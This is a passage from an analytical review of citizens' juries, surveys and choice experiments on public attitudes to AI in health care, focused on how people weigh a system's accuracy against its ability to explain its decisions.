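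The words "if any" allowed the jury to reject AI altogether. According to Carter, Aquino and Carolan (2024), *Supplementary methods and results*, the organisers spent several months refining the question with their experts and an independently chaired reference group with members from industry, regulation, consumer groups and clinical practice. The question in the invitation letter was instead how to use AI to check for diseases and who should decide. That wording assumes some use of AI, though the letter also included warnings that AI makes mistakes, often fails people who already miss out on care, and can erode health workers' skills.

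To recruit the jury, the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that selects participants by lottery, posted invitations to 6,000 randomly chosen households. It excluded people who worked in AI development or clinical jobs and people who couldn't speak English in a group. 109 eligible people replied, a response rate of 1.8%. An algorithm then selected people to match the population in gender, age, ancestry, education and place of residence. After two people withdrew and one replacement joined, the jury had 30 members. Each member received A$1,015 plus travel, meals and accommodation, and the organisers lent computers to those who needed them.

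The payments made it easier for people on low incomes to take part, but they couldn't make the other households reply. Carter and colleagues accept that the jurors may have been more civic-minded than other Australians, or more interested in the topic. Matching by age and education doesn't necessarily correct this. Kalayci and colleagues treated 1,151 British survey respondents as a pool of volunteers and selected panels from it for an imaginary assembly on climate change. Panels that matched the pool on demographics, and even on party support, were no closer to its level of concern about climate change than random samples were. The Australian jury had no quota for attitudes to AI, so its members may have been unusually keen on AI or unusually worried about it.

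Four expert witnesses each recorded a 10-to-15-minute video. The videos covered how AI works, how doctors currently screen for and diagnose disease, the benefits of health AI, and its harms. Each witness reviewed the other three drafts. The jurors also received a booklet with four case studies, questioned the witnesses, and after ten days listed what they still didn't know so that the researchers could find material on it. All four witnesses also co-authored the study, which makes it more important for jurors to know who chose them and why.

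The jury deliberated online over 15 days and then in Sydney for three days. Each juror spent at least six hours online, and the Sydney meetings took about 18 hours. The jurors learned about cognitive biases and agreed on their own ground rules. In Sydney they discussed benefits, harms and fairness, then chose the topics that needed recommendations. Groups of four to seven jurors drafted the text in their own words, and the whole jury commented on each draft. Outside organisations could watch under a formal agreement that restricted their influence.

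A recommendation needed 24 votes, or 86% of the 28 jurors who took part after two fell ill before the Sydney meeting. Such a high threshold ensures that nearly everyone supports the final text, but a trade-off on which the jury split 17 to 11 would have produced no recommendation.

The jury adopted 15 recommendations, 13 of them unanimously. The main ones were:

- a national charter for health AI, run by an independent board whose chair has no ties to the health system or to investors;
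- approval only for systems that perform at least as well as current practice;
- compulsory monitoring and reporting of performance, misuse and bad outcomes;
- training for health workers before they use a system;
- guidelines on patients' rights, including the choice to refuse AI;
- training data that represent Australia's diversity;
- encouragement of free and open-source software, partly so that the public and not private companies would own it.

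The written reasons include information that a vote count would leave out. One juror opposed making diverse training data compulsory because specialised datasets might serve some minority groups better. A survey would have recorded this juror as an opponent of diverse data, although the disagreement was about how to achieve fairness.

For the hospital, the rule about current practice could be decisive. If its own doctors miss 60 of every 1,000 cases, the explainable system, which misses 75, fails the test and the opaque one passes. If the doctors miss 80, both systems pass and the recommendations don't determine which is better. The jury wasn't asked how much accuracy to give up for an explanation. In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (2021), van der Veer, Riste and colleagues put that narrower question to two juries in England.

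### How rigorous the Australian jury was

A jury's recommendations carry more weight if the process was fair, but until recently there was no detailed way to check the whole process. Frost, Aquino and colleagues (2026) developed one, the Citizens' Jury Rigour and Improvement framework (C-JuRI), in *Towards Evidence of Rigour in Empirical Deliberative Democratic Methods*. It turns guidelines from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, into 77 items under 14 criteria. Evaluators look for evidence on each item in juror questionnaires, discussion transcripts and the organisers' documents.

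Frost and colleagues tested the framework on the Australian jury. They found evidence that it met 67 of the 77 items, though 11 of those left room for improvement. One item didn't apply, and the researchers had added six questions for jurors too late to ask them. The jury failed the remaining three:

- The organisers didn't publish the names of everyone who had influenced the jury's design.
- They didn't tell jurors who was responsible for choosing the evidence.
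- The people who chose the evidence didn't publicly declare any conflicts of interest.

All three failures concern who could have steered the jury, and so do several of the six unasked questions. Nobody asked the jurors whether the jury's question was biased, whether the facilitators had pushed them towards particular conclusions, whether the observers had interfered, or whether the evidence covered everything important. Nothing in the evaluation suggests that anyone manipulated the jury, but the evaluation is weakest on this point.

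The results on the discussion itself are better. The share of jurors who felt knowledgeable about AI rose from 11% to 86%, and jurors gave reasons and weighed trade-offs in the transcripts. All the jurors felt the group respected their opinions. However, nearly a third thought they had too little time, three disagreed that everyone had an equal chance to speak, and six commented that some people spoke more than others. Support for AI also increased during the process. This could be because of what jurors learned or how the witnesses presented the subject, and the evaluation can't separate the two.

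The evaluators weren't independent either. Three of the four had helped plan and run the jury, including its lead facilitator. The fourth, whom they invited to give an independent view, worked at the same research centre. Frost and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings rely on the evaluators' judgement and recommend adding an independent observer in future. The list of failures is more convincing than the total of 67, because the team had no reason to exaggerate its own mistakes.

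Few policymakers helped design the jury, and Frost and colleagues think more should have, with a commitment to respond. In the editorial *Artificial intelligence in health care*, Sullivan and Pointon (2024) argued that the jury's real value would depend on whether its recommendations were implemented promptly. According to the University of Wollongong's *National Australian Citizens’ Jury on Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Healthcare*, the jury led to a 12-member consumer panel on AI. New South Wales also invited Carter to join its health AI taskforce to help put the recommendations into practice.

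### Comparing the methods

| | Rating or forced-choice survey | Choice experiment | Citizens' jury |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Often 1,000 or more | 39 to over 2,000 in the review by Zhang and colleagues | Usually 20 to 50 |
| Information given | A few sentences | Short definitions and the levels of each option | Witnesses, documents and answers to questions, over days or weeks |
| Result | Share of people who hold a view or pick an option | Weights and exchange rates | Recommendations in the jurors' own words |
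| Reasons recorded | None, unless the survey has open questions | None | Written next to each recommendation |
| Cost | Low per person, higher with probability sampling | Low per person, plus specialist design and analysis | High per person |

A jury is a poor way to measure public opinion. If 55% of 28 randomly chosen people preferred one system, the margin of error would be about 18 percentage points either way, and jurors are volunteers rather than a pure random sample. But a jury can show what a varied group of people concluded after learning about the subject, which a survey of a thousand people who have read two sentences can't. Yao and colleagues rejected questionnaires completed in under two minutes, whereas the Australian jurors each worked for at least 24 hours.

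That work is expensive. Paying the 30 jurors cost about A$30,000, not counting flights, hotels and recruitment, and the project needed six hands-on researchers, while the team's earlier, shorter juries needed two or three. Carter and colleagues could afford only one jury of this kind, and some reviewers questioned whether a single jury was trustworthy. Several shorter juries would have shown whether different people reach the same conclusions, but each would have had less time to learn.

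The hospital could use the methods in sequence. A few days with a small group of patients might show that they care about something the managers hadn't considered, such as whether a doctor or a screen delivers the diagnosis. The hospital could then include that attribute in a choice experiment with several hundred people and estimate how many missed diagnoses they would accept in exchange for it. If it ran the experiment first, it would get precise weights for the managers' concerns but might miss the patients' concern entirely.

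## Whether support for a principle predicts judgement of a case

Many surveys ask how much people value transparency, privacy and fairness. The evidence so far suggests that the hospital can't rely on these ratings to predict which system its patients would choose, although the most direct test was small. If people who rate transparency highly also tended to choose the system that gives reasons, the hospital could use the ratings and save the cost of a choice experiment or a jury.

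### A direct test

Grassini, Taha Mamsheli and colleagues (2026), in *Potential for Harm and Privacy Are Top AI Ethics Concerns*, surveyed a representative sample of 300 UK adults. Participants rated the importance of fairness, transparency, privacy, non-maleficence and accountability, and judged how ethical six AI applications were. They strongly endorsed all five principles and gave non-maleficence and privacy the highest ratings. They judged health care diagnosis the most ethical application and autonomous weapons the least. But their support for a principle didn't predict how they judged the scenario on the same theme.

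People's general attitude to AI predicted their judgements of its applications better than the principles they endorsed did. Those who felt positive about AI judged all the applications more ethical, though the link was weaker for weapons. Knowledge of AI, trust in automation and willingness to take risks had little or no reliable effect.

A study that finds no link may have been too small to detect one. For a simple correlation, a study of 300 people has about an 80% chance of detecting a true value of 0.16, which would account for less than 3% of the differences between people's judgements. A study of that size is therefore unlikely to have missed a strong link just because it was too small. A weak link could exist, but it would be of little use to the hospital.

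The high ratings are a bigger worry, because they vary too little between people to predict much about how each person judges a case. The scenarios also match the principles only loosely. A scenario can raise the issue of privacy without making clear how well the system protects it, so two people who care equally about privacy may make different assumptions. A sharper test would give people two versions of the same scenario, one with an explanation and one without. If removing the explanation lowered approval more among people who rate transparency highly, support for the principle would help predict how people judge a case.

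It also matters that there were only six applications for five principles. A single judgement depends partly on accidents of wording and mood, which tend to cancel out over many judgements. Suppose support for a principle has a correlation of *r* with each single judgement, and the judgements have a correlation of *c* with one another. Its correlation with the average of *k* judgements is then:

*r* × √(*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*c*))

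With *r* = 0.2, *c* = 0.3 and ten scenarios, this comes to 0.33. A study with one scenario per principle could therefore easily understate how far people's principles guide them in general. But the hospital is buying one system, so a single case is the right test for its purposes.

### Australians on health and social services

Other surveys show how much judgements vary from one use of AI to another. In the Australian survey *The Adoption of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care and Social Services*, conducted in March 2020, 60% of respondents supported the development of AI in general. The survey then described six specific uses, each with benefits and drawbacks, and none had majority support.

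| Use of AI | Support | Gave a different answer from the general question | Of those, more negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better care for patients who share their health records | 42% | 60% | 71% |
| Extra checks on groups at high risk of welfare overpayment | 39% | 64% | 72% |
| Assigning parents to back-to-work support, with little chance to contest it | 35% | 65% | 76% |
| Job-service recommendations that staff can't explain | 31% | 67% | 80% |
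| Hospital recommendations that doctors can't explain | 29% | 66% | 81% |
| Systems that cause doctors to lose skills | 27% | 71% | 83% |

Part of the drop comes from the wording of the questions. The general question mentioned familiar, helpful examples and no drawbacks, while the specific ones mentioned both benefits and drawbacks. The results therefore show that general support poorly predicts what people will accept once they hear about the drawbacks, but not that people turn against AI merely because a question is specific.

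The survey also asked how important various features were in four other scenarios, including a machine that reads medical tests and a chatbot that advises carers about payments. The ratings differed little between scenarios. Accuracy ranked first and saving money last in all four, and the average rating for explanation stayed close to "very important". Yet only 42% opposed the hospital system that doctors couldn't explain. Many people evidently think explanation is very important without thinking that a hospital must reject a system that lacks it.

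The two uses without explanations got almost the same support, 29% in hospitals and 31% in job services, but 46% of respondents gave different answers to the two questions. Nearly equal numbers were more supportive of the hospital use and of the job services use, so the similar totals don't show that people have a settled view of explainability and apply it everywhere. Some may have had good reasons for answering differently, such as thinking that an unexplained diagnosis is more dangerous than unexplained career advice. Others may have ticked a neighbouring box on the five-point scale without meaning to express a different view. Repeating one question later in the survey would have shown how much of the variation was noise.

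In the survey's detailed results, 52% of respondents leaned towards human contact and discretion, 20% leaned towards the advantages of AI, and 28% chose the midpoint. The survey's claim that four in five Australians put human contact and discretion first is true only if it counts people who expressed no preference.

### Eight uses in the United Kingdom

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), produced with the Alan Turing Institute, is a stronger survey for comparing uses of AI. It surveyed 3,513 UK residents from a randomly recruited panel, and 62% of those invited took part. Everyone answered questions about all eight uses, so differences between uses can't be due to different people answering about each.

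People's views of AI varied widely even within health care. Most people (86%) thought AI that assesses the risk of cancer from a scan was beneficial, compared with 55% for robotic care assistants and 36% for mental health chatbots. A prediction based on support for beneficence or non-maleficence would have been the same for all three.

People's concerns also varied by use. When respondents picked their worries about each use from a list, 41% chose a lack of transparency in decisions for cancer scans, compared with 54% for decisions on loans and on welfare benefits and 57% for driverless cars. Part of the gap could be because a patient with a suspicious scan will usually have further tests, while someone refused a benefit may have only the decision itself to challenge.

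Facial recognition in policing is the clearest example of people seeing a principle at stake and still approving. Although 56% worried that the technology would gather and share personal information and 54% worried about false accusations, 91% thought it beneficial. Its average net score, calculated by subtracting each person's level of concern from their level of perceived benefit, was the second highest of the eight uses, after cancer scans. Concern also varied with who is at risk, as 39% of the public were concerned about facial recognition, compared with 57% of Black respondents.

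People's judgements can also shift while their principles stay the same. Concern about using AI to assess welfare claims rose from 44% in the 2022/23 survey to 59% in this one, though the exact size of the rise is uncertain because the two samples differed somewhat. A hospital that relied on an old survey of principles would miss such a change.

### Sceptics in Wales

Forcing people to rank principles avoids the problem that they rate them all highly. Pruski, Woolley and Withers (2025), in *Barriers and Facilitators to Health Care AI Adoption*, did this in an online survey of 309 people in Wales, of whom 130 were health professionals. They used the principles that Jobin and colleagues had found in AI guidelines, but left out trust because the people they consulted expected it to follow if developers applied the other ten properly.

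Respondents who opposed AI in health care put more emphasis on human autonomy than supporters or undecided people did. This suggests that how people rank principles, unlike whether they endorse them, may be connected to what they think of the technology. The evidence is weak, though, because only 31 respondents were opponents, anyone who saw an advertisement could take part, and the rankings weren't tested for statistical significance. People's views of medical AI could also influence their rankings, since someone who already dislikes it has a reason to put human control near the top.

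### Choosing between systems

*The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* asked 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia to choose between AI systems. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one setting: medical treatment, a bank loan or education. Participants then made 11 choices between two systems, each described by four of the eleven principles. If a system had "justice and fairness", for example, its designers had intended it to be fair, it prevented bias, and people could appeal its decisions.

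Privacy had the largest weight overall (0.226), followed by justice and fairness (0.176) and transparency (0.155). Solidarity was the baseline, set at zero, and sustainability was indistinguishable from zero. The setting changed the order. In medicine, the weight on avoiding harm was 0.150 above its average across the settings, a shift about as large as its overall weight of 0.144. For bank loans, it was 0.093 below average, and justice and fairness had the largest weight. In education, people gave less weight to fairness, transparency and avoiding harm. People were assigned to settings at random, so these differences are unlikely to come from the kinds of people in each group. But each person judged only one setting, so the experiment can't show how an individual's priorities change between settings.

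Countries differed in the same way. Australian participants gave privacy about twice as much weight as fairness, German participants gave the two roughly equal weight, and Chinese participants gave privacy about half as much weight as fairness.

All these weights are small. The largest gap between any two principles in the overall results is between privacy and solidarity. If two systems differ only in that one offers privacy and the other solidarity, the logit formula gives the one offering privacy a 56% chance of being chosen. The basic model fitted people's choices only slightly better than a coin toss would have, and allowing for country and setting improved the fit only a little. Knowing which principles a company advertises therefore does little to help predict which product a given person will pick.

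A further analysis sorted participants into four groups by their pattern of choices. The largest group, with 47% of participants, showed no clear preference except a slight one for responsibility. The researchers called this group "ethically disengaged" and suggested that its members trust institutions to supervise AI. The members may equally have been bored, or unable to tell what "trustworthiness as a core principle" would mean at a bank. A hospital could avoid some of these problems by telling people what a system does, such as how many cases it misses, instead of which principles its designers had in mind.

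### Taxation, bail and loans

For *Artificial Intelligence Ethics by Design*, Kieslich, Keller and Starke (2022) asked 1,099 people in Germany to judge systems for detecting tax fraud. The systems differed on seven features, including explainability, fairness, accuracy and privacy. On average the features mattered about equally, but different groups of people had quite different priorities. A tax office that took the average to mean that the public wants all seven features balanced equally could build a system that suited few people.

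Bansak and Paulson (2024) found a more stable pattern in *Public Attitudes on Performance for Algorithmic and Human Decision-Makers*. About 9,000 Americans chose between decision-makers, some human and some algorithmic, for either pretrial release or bank loans. The description of each decision-maker included how often released defendants committed crimes or borrowers defaulted, and the rates at which it wrongly turned down white people and people from minorities. The gap between these last two rates measured fairness.

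People tended to prefer a human when performance was the same, but they gave each aspect of performance much the same relative importance for humans and algorithms. So people's priorities can carry over from one case to another if only the decision-maker changes. They carried over less well in the experiment on users' preferences, where the decision itself changed. A hospital would therefore learn more from a study of human doctors making the same diagnosis than from a study of AI in banking.

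### Practitioners and the public

*How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* (Jakesch, Buçinca and colleagues, 2022) compared how 743 people representative of the US population, 755 crowdworkers (who do small paid tasks online) and 175 AI practitioners rated the importance of responsible AI values. The practitioners considered the values less important on average than the representative sample did, and emphasised different ones. Women and Black respondents considered the values more important than other respondents did.

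This is a reason for a developer not to treat its own staff as a stand-in for patients, but it doesn't establish that practitioners and patients would choose different diagnostic systems. If people's ratings of transparency don't reliably predict their own judgement of a case, then a gap between two groups' ratings doesn't reliably predict whether the groups would disagree about a case. To find out, researchers would have to give both groups the same case.

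### The principlist's reply

A principlist can accept most of these findings. For Beauchamp, each principle is an obligation that other obligations can override, so a principle should not decide every case it applies to. Someone can value privacy and support facial recognition to find missing people, but object to the same cameras in a staff canteen. Juries in England voted differently on accuracy and explanation in health care, recruitment and criminal justice, which a principlist would find less worrying than the same vote in all three.

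The reply depends on the variation following relevant differences between cases, and there is some evidence that it does. Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025), in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, asked 589 Americans about 100 things people might do with or to AI, from thanking an assistant to letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Each participant judged 12 of these, first ticking whether each one was risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural or likely to reduce accountability, and then rating how acceptable it was.

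Predictions based on these five qualities accounted for 91% of the variation in average acceptability ratings. The researchers fitted a model to 99 of the uses, predicted the average rating of the remaining one, and repeated this for every use. Risk and benefit alone accounted for 70%, so people were considering more than those two. The weights also depended on the setting, as balancing requires. Reduced accountability counted clearly against uses by organisations but hardly at all against personal ones.

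The 91% figure somewhat overstates how well the model explains people's judgements. Averaging the answers of around 70 people per use removes most individual disagreement, and someone who already dislikes a use may tick every bad quality on the list. To deal with this, the researchers gave equal weight to people who accepted a use and people who rejected it when measuring its qualities. The model then accounted for 47% of the variation, which is still substantial. The two groups mostly agreed about which uses were risky (a correlation of 0.69) but agreed much less about which were beneficial (0.20). Some apparent conflicts of values may therefore be disagreements about whether a use would help anyone.

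Eriksson and colleagues predicted the public's judgements from how people saw each case, not from how strongly they supported any principle. The researchers had to describe the nuclear system to people before learning that 94% thought it risky and 8% saw a benefit. Likewise, the hospital can't find out how patients see its two systems without describing the systems to them.

Balancing explains less well why Grassini and colleagues found no link within matching scenarios. If two patients differ only in how much weight they give to privacy, the one who gives it more should object more readily to a system that puts privacy at risk. Across 300 people, this should produce at least some link between principle and judgement. A principlist could blame the measurement, with some justification, since a rating of "very important" isn't a weight and the scenarios may have involved several principles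 at once. Principlism is also an account of how people ought to reason, and survey respondents who didn't have to give reasons may not have done much balancing. A study would be a fairer test if participants first specified their principles and defended their priorities.

In Eriksson and colleagues' study, seeming unnatural counted heavily against a use of AI, both in personal life and in organisations. This is awkward for principlists even if people do balance principles, because none of the eleven principles that Jobin and colleagues identified, or the four from medical ethics, is about naturalness. Some people who call a care robot unnatural may be objecting to a loss of dignity or human contact, which principles can accommodate, while others may only mean that it is unfamiliar. A hospital can't tell these objections apart if its survey only records a ticked box.

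## How the public weighs accuracy against explanation

In three studies, researchers asked the public something close to the hospital's question, and the results differ. In two English citizens' juries, most people chose the most accurate medical system even though it gave no reasons. In a Danish choice experiment, people cared far more about getting an explanation than about better performance. Respondents to a large British survey were evenly split. Much of the difference may come from the options the researchers offered, so the hospital can't simply adopt the result it prefers.

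### Two juries in England

In February 2019, van der Veer and colleagues held two five-day juries, one in Manchester and one in Coventry, with 18 members each. The 36 jurors came from 451 applicants, recruited mostly through a job website, and each juror received £500. They roughly matched the English population in age, gender and ethnicity. Before the juries began, 23 of the 36 said they were not very or not at all comfortable with more decisions becoming fully automated as the technology improves.

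The jurors had to say whether AI systems should give an explanation even if that makes their decisions less accurate. They first heard from four experts, who described the trade-off, explained the law, argued for accuracy and argued for explanation. They then considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, shortlisting job applicants, and selecting offenders for a rehabilitation programme instead of prosecution. Each time they chose between the same three systems, whose accuracy appears in the ICO's *Project explAIn* (2019), an interim report by the data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute:

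- **System A** was 75% accurate. It was an expert system, which follows explicit rules, so anyone could trace its reasoning from start to finish.
- **System B** was 85% accurate, about as good as a human expert. It was a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees. People could know which factors mattered but not how.
- **System C** was 95% accurate. It used deep learning and gave no explanation.

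The researchers picked these figures to give jurors a clear choice, not to describe real products.

| Votes of the 36 jurors | Stroke | Kidney transplant | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A (75%, full explanation) | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| System B (85%, partial explanation) | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| System C (95%, no explanation) | 31 (86%) | 33 (92%) | 9 (25%) | 8 (22%) |

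For strokes, jurors argued that an accurate diagnosis saves lives and that doctors don't usually explain how they reached one. For kidney transplants, one juror compared patients to lottery winners, who need to know that they have won but not the order in which the balls came up. Jurors also thought patients could do little with an explanation, because they can't change the medical facts behind the decision.

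A rejected job applicant can use the reasons for the rejection to do better next time. Jurors also doubted that there is one best person for a job, so they thought a less accurate shortlist would do less harm. In the criminal justice case, they wanted reasons that would reveal any bias and give offenders something specific to work on.

A few jurors thought explanations mattered in medicine too. One said more information could help prevent a second stroke, and a group in Coventry asked who would be responsible if an unexplained diagnosis led to a death.

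The two juries voted much the same way except on recruitment. Manchester's jurors gave each system six votes, while 14 of the 18 Coventry jurors chose System B, so the combined figure of 56% for System B depends heavily on one group of 18 people. The medical votes are more reliable. If the jurors had been a random sample voting independently, 31 votes out of 36 would put support for System C in the wider population between about 71% and 94%. Neither condition was quite met, since the jurors had volunteered and had discussed the cases together.

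The RSA's *Public services need citizen engagement on AI* reports a similar contrast between sectors in a separate set of British juries. Jurors worried about explainability in recruitment, but a key issue in health care was whether AI would lack empathy.

### What the jurors' votes leave open

A juror who chose System C for strokes refused to give up 10 percentage points of accuracy for a partial explanation, or 20 points for a full one. The hospital's two systems differ in accuracy by only 2.8 points, and someone who rejects a loss of 10 points might well accept one that small. The 86% vote for System C therefore doesn't mean that 86% of people would want the hospital to buy the opaque system.

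The jurors' general views also give the hospital some reason to explain. According to the ICO, most jurors thought that where a human would usually explain a decision, an AI system should give a similar explanation. Only one juror wanted AI to explain decisions that humans normally wouldn't, and none wanted explanations in every context. If the hospital's doctors normally tell patients which findings led to a diagnosis, the jurors' standard is a reason to choose the explainable system, provided the loss of accuracy isn't too great.

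The regulator also acknowledged that the questions may have encouraged jurors to think of the majority who would get a correct decision. Some people from industry who discussed the results asked whether jurors would have given up explanations so readily if they had imagined being misdiagnosed. This is a fair criticism, but asking jurors to imagine only a misdiagnosis would also be one-sided. A misdiagnosed patient has more use for an explanation, but System C would misdiagnose 5 patients in 100 and System B 15. A balanced question would ask jurors to imagine both a correct diagnosis and a misdiagnosis, and tell them how likely each was.

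### A choice experiment in Denmark

Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021), in *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, surveyed 1,027 Danish adults, 61% of those they invited. Each person made 12 choices between three medical AI systems and could reject all three. The systems differed in six attributes, which the researchers drew from two focus groups and earlier research.

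In the published figures, a doctor's responsibility for the final decision made up 46.8% of the total weight, explanation 27.3%, testing for discrimination 14.8% and performance 6.6%. The utilities used to calculate these percentages are more informative.

| Attribute | Least attractive level | Most attractive level | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility | The system is responsible (−1.900) | A doctor is responsible (1.900) | 3.800 |
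| Explanation | None (−0.836) | As explainable as a doctor's decision (1.106) | 1.942 |
| Discrimination | Not tested for bias (−0.602) | Tested for bias (0.602) | 1.204 |
| Performance | As good as a doctor (−0.319) | Significantly better than a doctor (0.267) | 0.586 |

The other two attributes, type of decision and severity of disease, had differences of 0.246 and 0.120. The published percentages match each attribute's highest utility as a share of the total. The usual importance formula uses the differences instead and gives 48.1% for responsibility, 24.6% for explanation and 7.4% for performance, which leaves the order unchanged.

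Going from no explanation to a full one added 1.942 to a system's utility, about 3.3 times as much as the largest gain in performance. If one system performs and explains itself as well as a doctor, and an otherwise identical system performs significantly better but explains nothing, the first system's utility is higher by 1.356. Using these averages in the logit formula, people would choose the first system about 80% of the time.

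Most of the value of an explanation came from reaching a doctor's standard. Systems that were "not as explainable" as a doctor had a utility of −0.270. This was only 0.566 above systems with no explanation, slightly less than the 0.586 people gave to the largest gain in performance. A hospital that buys an explainable system shouldn't assume that a list of findings on a screen will satisfy patients who expect the kind of explanation a doctor gives.

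### An even split in a British survey

The Health Foundation's *Attitudes to technology and AI in health care* (2026) reports a survey of 8,000 people in the UK, conducted between July and October 2025. The charity asked whether, when using AI in health care, it was more important to make the tools as accurate as possible or to be able to explain why they produced their results. Respondents were evenly split.

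The question gave no numbers, so people had to guess how much accuracy was at stake. The hospital can't learn from the even split whether 28 extra missed diagnoses are too many.

People had much clearer views on human involvement. In the same survey, 70% thought it more important that a human checks an AI tool's results than that patients get their test results as quickly as possible. In an experiment within the survey, the charity told half the respondents that staff would check the AI's decisions and the other half that they would not. Among those told there would be checks, 50% were happy for AI to choose a treatment for them and 35% were not. Support was much lower in the other half, and the gap was widest for diagnosis and treatment. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports that 91% of UK adults were concerned that computers could make important decisions without human input.

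The survey also found that only 24% of respondents agreed that AI systems diagnose illness more accurately than a doctor, while 36% disagreed. People who doubt the accuracy of medical AI have a good reason to ask for an explanation, since it gives their doctor a way to check the result. Some of the support for explanation may therefore come from people who care mostly about accuracy.

### What other choice experiments found

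The Danish result is unusual among choice experiments on health AI. Zhang and colleagues compared 30 applications in their review of these studies, and effectiveness, which includes diagnostic accuracy, ranked first in 17 of them. It ranked especially high in diagnosis. In systems that support doctors' decisions, practical features such as response time and ease of interaction ranked first more often.

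Only 11 of the 27 studies in the review's table included explainability, so the other 16 offer no evidence on how people weigh it. Of those 11, 10 also included effectiveness. Effectiveness ranked first in 11 of the 13 applications where people could weigh both. Responsibility ranked first in the other two, one in Denmark and one in Singapore.

The exceptions show that rankings depend heavily on which attributes a study includes. A South African study that included explainability but not effectiveness found explainability the most important attribute, while a Chinese study of patients that included both found it the least important. Rankings also depend on the range of levels tested for each attribute, so the 17 first places out of 30 suggest that accuracy usually matters a great deal, but are weaker evidence of how much accuracy people would trade for an explanation.

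### Why the answers differ

The Danish and English researchers offered participants AI systems with very different levels of performance. Ploug and colleagues left out systems that perform worse than a doctor because they assumed no hospital would introduce them, and they accept that including such systems would probably have made performance more important. Danish respondents could therefore choose a full explanation together with a doctor's standard of accuracy. The English jurors did not have that option, because their only fully explained system was 10 points worse than a human expert.

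The Danish experiment also described performance in words, so respondents had to decide for themselves what "significantly better" meant. A full explanation was worth 3.3 times whatever gain they had in mind. Assuming that every point of accuracy counts equally and that the middle level of explanation matches System B's, it is possible to work out which English system the average Dane would have chosen under different readings of "significantly better".

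| Gain that "significantly better" suggested | Worth of a full explanation | Worth of a partial explanation | English system with the highest utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 6.6 points | 1.9 points | System C |
| 5 points | 16.6 points | 4.8 points | System C |
| 10 points | 33.1 points | 9.7 points | System A |

If Danish respondents pictured a gain of 2 points, they valued a full explanation at 6.6 points. They would therefore not have given up 20 points for one, and would have voted with the English majority for System C. The average Dane would have preferred System A only if they pictured a gain of more than about 6 points. Even this estimate may overstate the appeal of System A, since people could well object more strongly to falling below a doctor's standard than to missing a chance to exceed it. The two studies may therefore have found similar priorities in people facing different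 choices.

On any of these three readings, the average Dane would prefer the hospital's explainable system, because a full explanation is worth more than 2.8 points. That prediction applies only if the explanations are as good as a doctor's and the system misses no more cases than the hospital's doctors do. The jurors never considered a gap smaller than 10 points, so their votes don't contradict the prediction.

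Responsibility is a less convincing cause. The Danish study treated it as a separate attribute, but the juries and the British survey question did not. Danish respondents could ask for a responsible doctor directly, while jurors who wanted somebody to answer for a fatal mistake could express this only by voting for a system that explains itself. That should have made explanation matter less in Denmark, but the raw results suggest the opposite.

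Responsibility could still affect how much people want an explanation from the machine. The jurors thought it was part of a doctor's job to tell transplant patients about a decision and answer their questions. They may have felt less need for reasons from the machine because they assumed a doctor would be there. In Denmark, the average value of an explanation also reflects choices in which the system was responsible, and people might have wanted an explanation more in those cases. Ploug and colleagues' published utilities can't confirm this, because the value of explanation in them is the same no matter who is responsible.

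The choice of witnesses may have pushed the medical juries towards accuracy. A kidney patient waiting for a donor and a support worker from the Stroke Association spoke to the jurors about the two medical cases. Recruitment staff and criminal justice experts spoke about the other cases, so jurors heard from people who would use those systems but not from a rejected applicant or an offender. Hearing from the kidney patient may have made jurors more aware of the harm a bad match can do, and a rejected applicant might have drawn their attention to the lack of reasons. Van der Veer and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of witnesses could have affected the comparison between sectors.

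Jurors also had much more information. They spent five days on the subject and heard a case for each side, while the Danish respondents read one paragraph warning that AI systems sometimes make errors and can be difficult to explain. The jurors had earlier been uncomfortable with automation but later supported System C. This doesn't prove that deliberation changed their minds, because the earlier question was about removing humans from decisions and didn't mention explanations.

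Differences between the samples probably explain less. In the Danish study, more educated people gave more weight to performance (0.659 in the most educated group and 0.179 in the least educated). Even the higher figure is well below the average of 1.106 for explanation, and a third of the English jurors had degrees, which is not an unusual share. Country and date could matter more. About 89% of the Danes had at least some trust in doctors, which may be why they wanted a doctor to be responsible, and people answering in 2025 had seen far more of AI than the jurors had in 2019.

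### A study that could separate the causes

The existing studies differ in all of these ways at once, so comparing them further won't show which cause matters most. To find out, researchers would have to ask one sample the same question and change one thing at a time. They could describe a single diagnosis, give accuracy as missed cases per 1,000 patients, and show examples of the explanations. The gaps in accuracy should range from about 1 to 20 percentage points, to include choices like the hospital's as well as the jurors'.

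The researchers would then randomly vary three conditions:

- The options either include systems that perform worse than a doctor or leave them out.
- The description makes a doctor responsible, makes the system responsible, or doesn't mention responsibility.
- Respondents watch an interview with a patient, an interview with a doctor, or no interview.

Detecting a difference between 50% and 60% support for an explainable system takes about 400 people in each group. No condition has more than three groups, so 1,200 people would be enough to test the main effects of all three conditions, because each respondent belongs to one group in every condition. Testing how the conditions interact would take more people.

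To find out what deliberation adds, the researchers could randomly assign part of the sample to citizens' juries and ask everyone the same questions again afterwards. They would need several juries, because members of the same jury influence one another. Ten juries of 18 would be much more informative than one meeting of 180. If the jurors' answers moved towards accuracy while everyone else's stayed the same, learning and discussion would be the likely reason.

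### Whether accuracy and explanation really conflict

Better engineering might remove the trade-off that all these studies ask people to make. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that accuracy and explanation often don't conflict when the data are a table of meaningful facts, such as age and test results. Carefully built simple models often do about as well on such data as complex ones. In one of her examples, a few rules based on age, sex and criminal record predicted reoffending about as accurately as COMPAS. The 15 jurors who gave up 20 points of accuracy in the criminal justice case may have accepted a loss that police forces can avoid.

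The conflict between accuracy and explanation is more plausible for medical scans, where a single pixel means little by itself. In 2021, Ploug and colleagues thought that the best-performing models were also the most opaque, though they didn't think this had to be so. The jury organisers knew that some experts considered the trade-off artificial. They kept it because a forced choice would show how much jurors valued explanations, and because highly accurate but opaque systems might become more common.

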